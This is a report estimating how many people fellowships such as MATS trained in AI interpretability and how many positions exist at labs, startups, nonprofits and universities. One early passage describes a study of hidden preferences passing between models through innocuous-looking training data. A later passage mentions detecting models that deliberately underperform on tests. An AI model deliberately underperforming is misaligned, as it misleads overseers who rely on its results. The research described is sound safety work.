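# The job market for AI safety researchers trained in interpretability

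## Interpretability training, its employers and the meaning of oversupply

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by studying its internal computation. It is a branch of AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and has been one of the most common subjects in the fellowships that bring newcomers into that field. People who finish those fellowships look for work at AI companies, startups, nonprofits, government institutes and universities. Whether there is enough work for them depends on how many people finish, how many jobs open, what employers want and what "enough" means.

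### What an interpretability researcher does

Engineers choose a training procedure for a language model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The procedure adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model's outputs improve. When the trained model processes a prompt, it produces more numbers, called activations, which are the intermediate results of its computation. Anyone with access to the model can look at all these numbers, but mostly nobody knows what they mean. In an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, compared interpretability research to biology. He said that training, like evolution, produces intricate structure that no one designed, and researchers try to find out what the structure is and what it does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and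 colleagues, 2026) defines mechanistic interpretability as the branch of the field that studies a model's internal mechanisms.

The daily work of interpretability research is experimental programming. A researcher guesses that a model represents some fact in its activations, such as that a request is harmful. To test this, the researcher trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect that fact from the activations, or alters the activations and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Much of the effort goes into ruling out more mundane explanations for the results.

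*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) is an example of interpretability research supported in 2026 by MATS, the largest technical AI safety fellowship. Earlier researchers had found that when a model instructed to love owls writes lists of numbers, and a second copy of the model is trained on those lists, the second copy tends to name owls as its favourite animal, although the lists never mention them. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues studied how the preference passes between the models. They averaged the first model's activations with the instruction and without it, then subtracted one average from the other to get a single direction in the space of activations. When they removed that direction while the first model wrote its numbers, the second model acquired almost none of the preference. When they dropped the instruction and added only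 the direction, the second model still acquired the preference. Training had also installed a closely matching direction in the second model, and undoing that change removed more than half of the effect. A single direction therefore explains most, but not all, of the transfer.

The question was narrow, the models were small and public, and a few experiments could answer most of it. A newcomer can manage a project of roughly that size in three months. Nanda writes in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)* that fellows in his section of MATS work in pairs to write one paper in 12 weeks, with an hour and a half of supervision a week, and often stay on afterwards to finish it.

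Interpretability is loosely defined. MATS's *Neel Nanda*, the page that describes his projects, includes reading and editing a model's written reasoning, without examining its internals, where that is the better tool. A broader definition covers more trainees and more jobs, so any comparison of the two has to use the same definition for both.

### The route in, and who pays for it

Interpretability is unusually easy to enter because teaching materials are plentiful and small experiments need little computing power, and most people can start alone. Nanda's *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025) recommends spending at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of a few days each, before any longer project. Some newcomers take a short course such as ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), which teaches the engineering behind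 the experiments.

The next step is a fellowship, a funded research placement in which a newcomer works under an experienced mentor. It usually lasts about three months. MATS, which has run cohorts since 2021, normally asks for 40 hours a week over 10 to 12 weeks and promises at least an hour a week with a mentor. For winter 2027, it offers a stipend of $19,200, a computing budget of $24,000 and free housing. Its seven tracks include policy and biosecurity, so a MATS fellow may not be training in interpretability.

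Many fellows then enter the extension phase, a further 6 to 12 months of funded research. *Applying to MATS* puts the share who continue at about 75%, while *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, a recruitment notice, puts it at over 80% and lists a stipend of $7,680 a month. In 2024 the extension lasted four months and fellows had to secure their own grants to join it, according to the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*. This change affects how to read job figures, because a fellow from the 2024 cohort was looking for work within months, whereas one who finishes in December 2026 may not need a job until late 2027.

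After that, researchers take a job, start a PhD or do independent research, living on grants or savings without an employer. Fellowships help with the job search partly through personal connections. Nanda's guide calls most references close to useless because referees exaggerate, and notes that a fellowship mentor often knows the people who are hiring.

Philanthropy pays for much of this route, and Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, funds a large part of it. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists cash gifts totalling about $20.9 million for 2025, of which about $20.0 million came from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, the foundation of Coefficient Giving's main donors. Open Philanthropy's grants list shows $2.3 million in 2025 for fellowships at another programme, ERA. The funder also supports individuals directly, through *Career Development and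 Transition Funding* and other grants. For example, Linda Linsefors worked on *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) with a grant from Coefficient Giving.

Interpretability research has other sources of funding. Anthropic runs its own fellowship, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of language models' default persona, came out of that programme and MATS. Schmidt Sciences offered $300,000 to $1 million per project in its *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*. University groups can also draw on public science budgets. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists the Israel Science Foundation, the European Union and the American defence research agency DARPA in its acknowledgements, as well as Coefficient Giving.

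Coefficient Giving funds both training and some of the research that trainees go on to do, so its budget affects the supply of researchers and the demand for them. A cut would mean fewer new fellows and less grant money for those who had already finished.

### The five kinds of employer

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, develop the most capable models. Startups sell interpretability tools or services, and one of them, Goodfire, also publishes research such as *Manifold Steering*. Nonprofits include FAR AI and EleutherAI. The best-known government employer is the UK's AI Security Institute, where, according to Nanda, two of his former fellows lead research teams. Universities employ faculty and postdoctoral researchers and take PhD students. These groups work together closely. For example, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al.,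 2025) had co-authors at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the startup Leap Laboratories, FAR AI, EleutherAI, Harvard and MIT.

Interpretability positions differ in how long they last and what skills they require. A PhD gives a trainee paid interpretability work for several years, after which they return to the job market. Nanda's guide warns that the skills a person can build through independent research are often good enough for an academic lab, but that most industry labs set a much higher engineering bar because their researchers work in a large codebase shared with hundreds of colleagues.

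### What oversupply means, and what would show it

Oversupply means that more qualified people are seeking interpretability work at the going pay than there are positions open to them. If a lab turns down a hundred applicants because none of them can do the job, the lab has a shortage, even if the applicants have certificates. Someone who tried interpretability for three months and decided against it is no longer part of the supply. The number of people trained by a programme is therefore an upper limit on the number of qualified job-seekers it has produced.

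A surplus could show itself in three ways, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

*Unemployment* is the most visible form of oversupply. Evidence for it would be a substantial group of former trainees who, some months after their funding ended, have no job, PhD place or grant and are still looking. Evidence against it would be nearly everyone finding paid work within a normal search period, provided survey non-respondents were doing about as well as respondents. Extension fellows and grant holders should be counted separately, since they have an income but no lasting position yet. Low unemployment would not rule out oversupply, because people who can program and run machine-learning experiments can find other work, and most will do so before they spend a year without pay.

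Those people would appear instead as *forced pivots*. A forced pivot is a move out of interpretability by someone who wanted to stay but could not find a position or funding. Evidence for one would be a record of applications and rejections in interpretability followed by work elsewhere, ideally with the person's own statement that they would have stayed. Evidence against one would be that the person turned down an interpretability offer, or left because they had come to think other work more useful. Forced and voluntary moves can look identical on a CV, which makes this the hardest of the three effects to establish. "Pivot" has a different meaning in Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, which describes his team's turn away from the complete reverse-engineering of models. That was a change of method by people who still had their interpretability jobs.

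*Lower standards* is the loosest of the charges, because it can refer to admission to the programmes, to pay or to the quality of research. Evidence for it would be programmes that admit weaker applicants than before, pay that falls relative to similar machine-learning work, or papers with more errors and less substance. Steady results on the same measures would count against it. A programme that lowers its bar adds to the number of job-seekers, so weaker admissions may cause a surplus rather than result from it. Hiring standards should rise in a surplus, because employers with too many good applicants can be choosier, and a lab that starts to accept weaker candidates is probably short of people. Research quality can also fall for reasons unrelated to jobs, so a decline would count as evidence only if it were linked to competition for posts.

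### Stock and flow

A job-seeker's chances depend on flows (how many trained people and positions come and go in a year). Comparing stocks (how many of each there are at one date) can therefore give the wrong answer about oversupply.

In a hypothetical field, all 500 positions are filled. Training programmes have produced 300 people so far, all of whom work in the field, and the other 200 positions went to people who arrived by other routes. Each year employers create 40 new positions and 20 people leave the field for good, which makes 60 openings. The programmes train 100 newcomers a year. In this example every opening goes to one of them, which is a generous assumption.

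| End of year | Total positions | People ever trained | Openings that year | New trainees that year | Trainees still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 540 | 400 | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| 2 | 580 | 500 | 60 | 100 | 80 |
| 3 | 620 | 600 | 60 | 100 | 120 |

In all three years there are more positions than people ever trained, so the field looks short of staff when those totals are compared. But the number of trained people waiting for a job grows by 40 a year. It would grow faster if experienced engineers from outside took some of the openings, as they presumably would.

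Openings also depend far more on how fast the field is growing than on how big it is. If employers in the example stopped creating posts, the total number of posts would stay the same, but openings would drop from 60 a year to 20. The opposite error is also possible, because a field with more trained people than posts could still place every newcomer during a hiring boom if the older trainees had long since settled elsewhere.

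### Why seniors can be scarce while juniors queue

A single total for "interpretability researchers" also combines senior and junior people. Hiring managers often describe a shortage of people who can mentor and lead. There can be a surplus of beginners at the same time, because a beginner cannot fill a senior post and a programme cannot produce a senior researcher in three months. What beginners lack is mainly research taste, which is good judgement about which problems and experiments are worth doing. Nanda explains in his call for applicants that this taste develops slowly because a researcher may need months to learn whether a choice of problem was a good one.

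The field is also young. According to 80,000 Hours, perhaps a handful of people worked on mechanistic interpretability around 2020, so very few can have long experience of it now. How long a beginner needs to become senior is uncertain, but Nanda said in the same 80,000 Hours interview that someone who joins a small, fast-growing field can become one of its most experienced people "extremely fast". If that still holds, the gap could close within a few years, provided juniors can find paid work in the meantime.

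A shortage of senior researchers can produce a surplus of junior ones, because juniors need supervision. Suppose a lab has four senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors. It has room for twelve juniors and must turn away a thirteenth good applicant, even if it has the money to hire one. Fellowships face the same limit. For the cohort that began in January 2026, Nanda planned to take about 32 candidates through a five-week trial and to supervise about eight of them afterwards. Training more beginners would lengthen the queue at such a lab for some years before any of them could supervise others.

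## Programme records: how many people were trained in interpretability

This count starts with MATS because it is the largest programme and publishes the size of its cohorts. MATS doesn't break those figures down by research subject, so estimating how many people it trained in interpretability means multiplying the total headcount by the share who worked on it. That share is much less certain than the headcount, which is fairly reliable.

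### How many fellows MATS has had

MATS's *Summer 2022* lists 31 fellows and 7 mentors in the first full-scale cohort. *Summer 2025* lists 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and *Summer 2026* lists a planned 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, gave a running total of 446 fellows in a January 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. The recruitment post *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* gives the same figure. His total excludes another 200 to 300 people who attended only training programmes that MATS helped to run. Some of them probably learned interpretability. In winter 2023–24, for example, Neel Nanda's candidates took a month-long remote course ending in a research sprint that helped decide who became a fellow. Those not selected still received a month of interpretability training. Kidd did not say how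 many of the 200 to 300 came by that route.

The total of 446 is hard to reconcile with an older one. MATS listed 344 scholars on its homepage before the winter 2024–25 cohort began. Adding the 98 from summer 2025 makes 442, which leaves only four people for the winter 2024–25 cohort. Either the 344 already included the people admitted for that winter, or MATS later adopted a narrower definition of a fellow. If the 344 did include them, the 446 must leave out the cohort that started in January 2026. That would be consistent with the total of "500+" in a June 2026 recruitment notice on DMANET (2026), a mailing list for researchers in discrete mathematics and algorithms.

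MATS used to run two cohorts a year. *MATS Autumn 2026 fellowship apply by June 7th* announced a move to three, with the first autumn cohort running from 28 September to 4 December 2026. Cohorts therefore began in January, June and September 2026, and the next starts on 19 January 2027. *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, MATS's analysis of admissions for summer 2026, gives the normal cohort size as about 120, which would mean about 360 fellows a year. The total for 2026 may have been smaller, because the rise from 446 to "500+" shows only that the January cohort had at least 54 people. If the autumn cohort was of normal size, about 740 people had been MATS fellows by early December 2026.

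### What share of them worked on interpretability

Two figures exist, from cohorts two years apart, and they measure different things.

The winter 2023–24 programme had 63 fellows, and 52% of the presentations at the end of it featured interpretability research. The share of fellows trained in interpretability may be different, because a project that used an interpretability method alongside several others could count towards the 52%, and fellows who worked together could give one talk between them.

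The other figure, 26%, comes from Kidd's interview with The Cognitive Revolution. The host asked how many mentors worked in each research area, and Kidd replied that the current programme was about 27% evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do), 26% interpretability and 18% oversight and control, with the rest in agency, governance and security. He then compared the number of "people doing evals" with the number doing security, so it is unclear whether his percentages referred to mentors or fellows.

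The difference matters because some mentors take far more fellows than others. In summer 2025 the average was fewer than two fellows per mentor, whereas Nanda planned to supervise about eight in the cohort that began in January 2026. Suppose that 15 of the 57 mentors in summer 2025, or 26%, had worked on interpretability. If one of them took eight fellows and the other 56 mentors shared the remaining 90 equally, the interpretability mentors would have had about 30 of the 98 fellows, or 31%. So if Kidd was describing mentors, the share of fellows working on interpretability was probably a little higher than 26%.

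Some of the drop from 52% to 26% is probably real. After the winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS planned to move its portfolio away from interpretability, which it thought had become too dominant.

Admissions data do not show what share of MATS fellows train in interpretability, because MATS now sorts applicants into tracks that cut across research subjects. According to MATS, it made 126 offers for summer 2026, 107 to people who had chosen the Empirical track and 36 to people who had chosen Theory. Applicants could choose more than one track, and both of these include interpretability. The Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit that took fellows that summer, wanted mathematicians to work on explaining how neural networks produce their behaviour. A large group of mentors from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere offered projects on subjects ranging from model internals to security.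 MATS told applicants that this group would assign fellows to projects only in the second week, so nobody could know on the first day how many of those fellows would train in interpretability.

### The MATS range, and a check on it

Applying the two shares to 446 fellows gives about 116 to 232 people trained in interpretability by January 2026. A cohort of 120 would add about 31 more at the lower share.

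This estimate depends on one cohort's share holding for every cohort, on the share of talks or mentors approximating the share of fellows, and on everyone defining interpretability the same way. The first assumption is the weakest. MATS set out to reduce interpretability's share, so 52% is probably too high for recent cohorts and 26% too low for early ones, and the true number probably lies inside the range.

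Counting only Nanda's fellows gives a lower but firmer count, because it requires no assumption about shares. MATS says he has worked with about 60. A biography on the same page lists about 50 alumni. The difference may be fellows who had not yet finished, or the 50 may be an older count. Nanda defines interpretability broadly, so a few of the 60 may have done little work on model internals.

Even so, the count makes the bottom of the range look too low. If MATS had trained only 116 people in interpretability and 50 of them were Nanda's, its other interpretability mentors would have trained 66 between them in four years. In the interview, Kidd named several of those mentors, at Goodfire and the research groups Timaeus and Simplex. A total of 66 is possible, but it would be low for that many mentors.

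### Fellows trained elsewhere

Anthropic's fellowship is the next largest programme with a recent headcount. The company reports more than 200 fellows since early 2025, each of whom works on a research project for four months. It lists mechanistic interpretability as one of six research areas but doesn't say how many fellows work in each. If fellows were split equally among the areas, about 33 would have worked on interpretability. If the share were 26%, as at MATS, the number would be 52. Fellows' work has included an open-source tool that traces some of the steps a model takes towards a particular output. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) describes projects in security and machine learning as well as safety, so some of the 200 may not be safety researchers.

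For three smaller programmes, the best numbers come from LinkedIn. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay's study of more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships, includes 84 people from ERA, 67 from Pivotal and 31 from PIBBSS. These counts are too low, because Clay could find only people who had listed their fellowship. Clay found 218 MATS fellows, about half of the 446 that MATS reported. If people at the other three programmes were equally likely to list their fellowship, the true numbers would be roughly 170 for ERA, 135 for Pivotal and 65 for PIBBSS, or 370 in total.

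Any estimate of how many of those 370 people studied interpretability is a guess. ERA also trains people in governance, which would lower its share. PIBBSS's share could be well above average, since Kidd described it as a place for speculative work on interpretability and on how agents behave. If the share across the three programmes were 26%, as at MATS, they would have trained about 97 people in interpretability.

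Counting ARENA, SPAR, LASR Labs, Astra and AI Safety Camp would raise the total further, but by less than their enrolments, because some of their participants are already in the MATS count. Clay found 13 people who had gone directly between MATS and SPAR, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA. Whether to include people who have taken only ARENA depends on the definition of "trained", because they have learned some interpretability methods without doing a research project.

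### The forecast of 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), a review of published writing on hiring in the field, gives a much larger number of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows expected to graduate in 2026 alone. It includes neither a method for this estimate nor a list of programmes.

The forecast appears in a discussion of technical research, which suggests that it covers technical fellows. But Zurek also warned that sources on hiring often leave "research" undefined and sometimes count legal and policy work as research. Zurek guessed that governance fellowships produce graduates in the "mid-hundreds" each year. If the forecast includes them and they number about 500, the technical total is 1,500 to 2,000.

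Both versions far exceed what the programmes with headcounts can account for. MATS had about 290 fellows in its three cohorts of 2026, if the January cohort was near its minimum of 54. Anthropic had 200 fellows over roughly 20 months, or about 120 a year. Even the low end of the forecast exceeds their combined total by some 1,600 people. The nine fellowships in Clay's study cannot account for the difference either, since doubling the number of profiles Clay found gives only about 1,300 people across all the years those programmes had run.

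The forecast may be too high, or it may include many short, part-time or remote programmes, in which case a typical graduate has had much less training than a MATS fellow. Both could be true, and there is no way to tell without a list of programmes.

The forecast also counts graduations, so someone who completes two programmes is counted twice. The simplest correction is to count people only at their first fellowship. In Clay's study, 12.4% of fellows had already done another fellowship, so this correction lowers the forecast to between 1,750 and 2,190 new people. The reduction should probably be larger, because people are less likely to list a minor programme on LinkedIn than a prestigious one.

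If 26% of the technical newcomers studied interpretability, as at MATS, the year's total would be between about 340 and 570. The low estimate removes governance fellows from the lower figure, and the high estimate assumes the higher figure is entirely technical. There is no particular reason to expect the other programmes to match MATS's share, but no better data exists.

### A low and a high estimate

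The low estimate counts 26% of MATS fellows, a sixth of Anthropic fellows and no one from other programmes. The high estimate uses the top of Zurek's forecast for 2026. For earlier years, it adds 52% of the 446 MATS fellows and 26% of fellows from ERA, Pivotal and PIBBSS. Both estimates subtract 12.4% to avoid double-counting people who attended more than one programme.

| Estimate | New interpretability trainees in 2026 | All interpretability trainees by December 2026 |
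|---|---|---|
| Low | about 85 | about 200 |
| High | about 570 | about 860 |

Most of the gap between 200 and 860 comes from the forecast. Without it, applying the generous shares to the five programmes with headcounts gives a total of about 400. A range of 200 to 400 is therefore more believable for people who have done a full-time fellowship with a research mentor. The higher figures are relevant mainly if employers consider graduates of shorter programmes for the same jobs.

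The number of people trained could exceed even 860, because that figure leaves out Anthropic's 2025 fellows, everyone who finished ARENA, SPAR, LASR Labs, Astra or AI Safety Camp before 2026, and PhD students who learned interpretability at a university without doing a fellowship.

A list of every fellow, with the subject of their main project and any earlier fellowships, would narrow the range more than further arithmetic. ERA already publishes something close to it. The technical group in ERA's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* includes one person who studies the internal mechanisms of large AI systems and another who has worked on AI control and on making models forget information, so a reader can sort the fellows by subject by hand. A biography in *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* mentions earlier fellowships at both LASR Labs and MATS, the detail needed to avoid counting the same person three times.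 MATS has an online database of its fellows' papers, but Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that fellows had produced much more than it shows. Counting from the papers would also miss fellows who published nothing, who may well be having the most trouble finding a job.

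## Staff counts: how many interpretability positions exist

Employers rarely publish the size of their interpretability teams. The best evidence is one count of the whole AI safety field, a looser survey of the same field, and a few remarks from people who have worked on the teams. All of it dates from 2025, so comparing it with the 2026 fellows requires some projection.

### McAleese's count of the field

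*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which Stephen McAleese published on the forum LessWrong in September 2025, lists about 70 organisations that work on technical AI safety and estimates the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each. McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he called "an intuitive guess". The organisations still active in 2025 had an estimated 604 FTEs. Some of these are not research jobs, because the total includes 48 FTEs at MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety, which mainly train researchers or give them somewhere to work.

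McAleese also fitted a curve to the number of technical FTEs from 2010 to 2025 and found that it had grown by 21% a year. He assumed that every organisation had been its present size since its founding, so he counted 30 safety FTEs at Google DeepMind in 2010. One reader objected that the resulting figure for 2015, about 50 FTEs, was too high, and McAleese agreed.

The same assumption distorts the growth rate. If an existing lab doubles its safety team, the method also doubles its staff count for every earlier year, so the hiring doesn't appear as growth. The 21% therefore reflects almost entirely the founding of new organisations. McAleese estimated about 300 technical FTEs in 2022, and an increase from 300 to 604 in three years is growth of 26% a year. But some of that increase comes from organisations missing from the 2022 list, so the higher rate may be no more accurate than the lower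 one.

### The interpretability share

McAleese gave each organisation a single category. Ten active organisations fall under interpretability and together have 122 FTEs, or 20% of the total. They are Anthropic (40), Goodfire (29), Transluce (15), David Bau's research group (12), Timaeus (8), Max Tegmark's group (5), Tilde (5), Guide Labs (4), Simplex (2) and Decode Research (2).

Assigning each organisation to one category works well for Goodfire but badly for a large lab. All 40 of Anthropic's FTEs count as interpretability, although Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists interpretability as one of 13 safety teams at the company. Google DeepMind's 30 FTEs count as miscellaneous research, so the total of 122 excludes its interpretability team. It also excludes everyone at OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, FAR AI and EleutherAI.

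### Whether the count is too low

Several readers thought the figures for the big labs looked low. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people, against 30 in the table. Another was surprised by the numbers for both Google DeepMind and Anthropic and asked for their source. McAleese replied that he had used the labs' research agendas and publications, and had tried to count only teams working full-time on safety or interpretability. He accepted that he could be underestimating two companies that had grown so fast, and added that staff who work on safety only some of the time could add a lot to the effective total.

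A third reader estimated that McAleese's latest count was too low by 50% to 100%, because his figure for 2016 had risen over time. In 2022 he had put it at under 50 technical researchers, and by 2025 he put it at over 100. If each update finds people who had already been in the field for years, the latest count is presumably missing people too.

McAleese gave two possible reasons for the revisions, a longer list of organisations and a new formula. Under the old formula, each organisation started with one person and added staff steadily, whereas the new one uses the current headcount throughout. The new formula weakens the reader's argument because it raises the past figures even though no more researchers were found. The longer list supports the argument, since a list that was incomplete in 2022 is probably still incomplete. For example, it omits Leap Laboratories, the startup with a co-author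 on *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. McAleese's total is therefore probably too low, but twice that number looks more like an upper limit than a best guess.

Arb Research gives much larger numbers. Its reviewers split technical safety into research agendas, spent about two hours on each, and estimated a range of FTEs for most of them. The estimates for the 14 interpretability agendas total 384 to 934 FTEs.

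That sum counts many people more than once. Neel Nanda appears under five of the 14 headings. "Pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability" have the same estimate, 30 to 60 FTEs, and list the same ten people. Two of the ten, the philosopher David Chalmers and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, don't hold interpretability posts. The largest heading, reverse engineering, has 100 to 200 FTEs. If nobody is counted twice under one heading, the survey supports a total of at least 100. The total is probably well above that, because work such as tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data involves partly different people.

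The survey also uses a broader definition than McAleese's count. It is based on papers, so it includes academics who publish on interpretability but don't belong to an AI safety organisation. The supply estimate leaves out university-trained PhD students, so using the survey's higher numbers for positions would also require adding those students to it.

### Frontier labs

Anthropic's interpretability team is the largest with a published estimate. Nanda, who was about the fourth person to join it, said in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025 that it had grown to "like 25+ people or something". This is a former employee's guess, but it refers to the interpretability team, while McAleese's figure of 40 may refer to a different group.

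The team has probably grown since then. Anthropic's *Research Manager, Interpretability*, an undated recruitment notice, offers no management posts but says the company is "actively growing" its staff of interpretability engineers and scientists. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to investigate misbehaviour by its models.

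In the same 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin put Nanda's Google DeepMind team at about eight people, and Nanda didn't correct him. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the team published in December 2025, has eight named authors, including Nanda. This is weak confirmation, because an author list can leave out colleagues or include outsiders, but it gives no sign that the team grew rapidly in the second half of 2025.

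OpenAI has an interpretability team within its Safety Systems group, according to Arb Research, which gives no headcount. McAleese's figure of 15 FTEs for OpenAI covers all of its technical safety research. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* describes talks between OpenAI and Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership. An acquisition would move up to a few dozen existing positions from the startup count to the lab count without creating any.

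### Startups, nonprofits and government

Goodfire, with 29 FTEs, was the second-largest interpretability employer in McAleese's table, ahead of every nonprofit and university group. Because Goodfire is a startup and needs to sell a product, a few of the 29 may do jobs other than research. The other two interpretability startups in the table, Tilde and Guide Labs, had nine FTEs combined.

The nonprofits are small. Transluce, which builds AI tools for explaining other AI systems, had 15 full-time-equivalent staff, and Timaeus, which studies how structure develops inside a model during training, had eight. Simplex and Decode Research had two each. A two-person organization might hire one newcomer in a good year and could close if it lost a single grant.

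FAR AI had 15 technical FTEs and EleutherAI had five, but both also do other kinds of safety research, and McAleese did not split their staff by subject. His categories can also obscure interpretability work. He lists Cadenza Labs's three people under the safety of language models, but Arb Research puts Cadenza first among those building lie detectors for AI models, which is partly interpretability work.

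The UK AI Security Institute had 50 technical FTEs, and McAleese classes all of them as working on evaluations. But at least some do interpretability. Arb Research lists work by Joseph Bloom and colleagues at the institute on detecting, from a model's internals, whether it is deliberately underperforming on a test. It is unclear how many of the 50 do this kind of work.

### Universities

The two academic groups in McAleese's interpretability category have 17 FTEs, 12 under David Bau and five under Max Tegmark. McAleese does not separate PhD students, postdoctoral researchers and faculty, although these positions affect the job market very differently.

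*Faculty posts* are the scarcest. Each group has one professor at its head, so if the totals include the professors, two of the 17 FTEs are faculty. A post opens when a professor leaves or a university creates a new chair, and hardly anyone who has just finished a fellowship could fill it.

Postdoctoral posts last a few years and normally require a doctorate, which a minority of fellows already have. The table doesn't show how many of the other 15 FTEs are postdocs.

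*PhD places* are the academic positions most fellows could realistically get, and they are temporary. If all 15 of the remaining FTEs were PhD students on five-year places, and their groups were not growing, three places would open each year and three people would finish and start looking for work. A count of lasting jobs should therefore exclude PhD places, which would put the total between 107 and 122, depending on how many of the 15 are PhD students.

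Some students take jobs before finishing their PhDs. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had persuaded Josh Engels to leave an interpretability PhD a few years early to join the Google DeepMind team, and he advised others to do the same if a better research job came up.

The true number of academic positions must be well above 17. McAleese's table omits Yonatan Belinkov, Christopher Potts and the Insight + Interaction Lab, all of whom Arb Research names as working on interpretability. The table counts the groups of Jacob Steinhardt (nine FTEs) and David Krueger (15 FTEs) under other subjects, though Arb Research lists both men under interpretability agendas.

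### A total by employer

| Employer | FTEs or people | Who is counted | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25 or more | interpretability team | July 2025 | 80,000 Hours |
| Google DeepMind | about 8 | interpretability team | July 2025 | 80,000 Hours |
| OpenAI | no figure | interpretability team | 2025 | Arb Research |
| Goodfire | 29 | whole organisation | September 2025 | McAleese |
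| Tilde and Guide Labs | 9 | whole organisations | September 2025 | McAleese |
| Transluce | 15 | whole organisation | September 2025 | McAleese |
| Timaeus, Simplex and Decode Research | 12 | whole organisations | September 2025 | McAleese |
| FAR AI and EleutherAI | 20 | all technical safety staff | September 2025 | McAleese |
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | all technical safety staff | September 2025 | McAleese |
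| Bau and Tegmark groups | 17 | faculty, postdocs and students together | September 2025 | McAleese |

The rows that cover only interpretability employers or teams add up to 115. If a fifth of the 70 people at FAR AI, EleutherAI and the AI Security Institute work on interpretability, the same share as in the whole field, that adds another 14. An OpenAI team the size of Google DeepMind's would bring the total to about 137.

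That is close to McAleese's 122, because two of his errors nearly cancel out. He probably included people at Anthropic who don't do interpretability, and he left out the teams at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The complaint that he undercounted the big labs therefore applies more to his total for AI safety than to his total for interpretability. The interpretability total mainly lacks university groups and any hiring since September 2025.

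### Comparing the stocks

If the 122 positions grew by 21% a year from September 2025, there were about 155 by December 2026, or about 310 if the true starting number was twice as high. By then, about 200 to 400 people had trained in interpretability through a full-time fellowship with a research mentor.

The two ranges overlap, so there could be anything from a modest surplus of positions to more than two trainees for each position. The ranges are also a poor measure of who is looking for work. Nanda took one of the earliest places on Anthropic's team before most of the fellowships existed, and early entrants like him still hold many of the positions. Many of the 200 to 400 trainees already have jobs, are in the middle of a PhD or an extension phase, or never wanted an interpretability career.

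### Comparing the flows

The annual comparison is more useful but easy to get wrong. Six hundred FTEs growing by 21% a year means about 126 new technical positions (600 × 0.21). A MATS cohort of 120 contains about 31 interpretability fellows (120 × 0.26). Together, these figures suggest four new jobs for every fellow.

The 126 new positions cover every branch of technical safety over a whole year, while the 31 fellows are in interpretability alone and come from one of three cohorts a year. Interpretability accounts for 20% of the positions, so its share of the growth is about 26 a year. Three full cohorts would contain about 94 interpretability fellows, or between three and four for each new interpretability position, without counting fellows from other programmes.

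The previous section's low estimate was about 85 new interpretability trainees for 2026, after correcting for repeat fellows and including Anthropic's programme. That is still more than three trainees for each new position.

Most of those 85 will go through an extension phase before they look for a job. Many will reach the market in 2027, when the field would be larger and the same growth rate would produce about 31 new positions instead of 26. The delay improves their chances a little, but less than it would if the number of fellows were not also rising.

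### How the answer changes with the assumptions

Three of the assumptions behind the estimate of 26 new positions a year are doubtful. The first is that McAleese counted everyone. If the field has 244 people instead of the 122 he counted, the same growth rate would create 51 new positions a year.

The calculation also leaves out the jobs that open when employers replace people who leave interpretability for good. No source gives a departure rate, so the table below uses 10% a year as an illustration, which would add about 12 openings a year in a field of 122. Moves between interpretability teams add no net openings, because the researcher vacates one post and fills another. Nick Cammarata, for example, is a former OpenAI researcher who now works at Goodfire, according to The Information.

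Finally, fellows compete for jobs with people who learned interpretability during a PhD, with experienced engineers and with scientists from other fields. In the last two rows of the table, these other candidates fill half of the openings, which is again an illustrative figure.

| Assumptions | Positions | Openings a year for fellows | New trainees (85) per opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's figures, nobody leaves | 122 | 26 | 3.3 |
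| 10% leave each year, employers replace them | 122 | 38 | 2.2 |
| Same, true count 50% higher | 183 | 57 | 1.5 |
| Same, true count twice as high | 244 | 76 | 1.1 |
| True count twice as high, outsiders take half | 244 | 38 | 2.2 |
| McAleese's count, outsiders take half | 122 | 19 | 4.5 |

Trainees outnumber openings in every row, but a slightly higher growth rate would close the gap in the fourth. At 26% a year, the rate implied by McAleese's two estimates, a field of 244 with the same departures would have 88 openings for 85 trainees. This outcome requires the highest estimate of the undercount, the higher growth rate and no competition from outsiders, and these conditions are unlikely to all hold at once.

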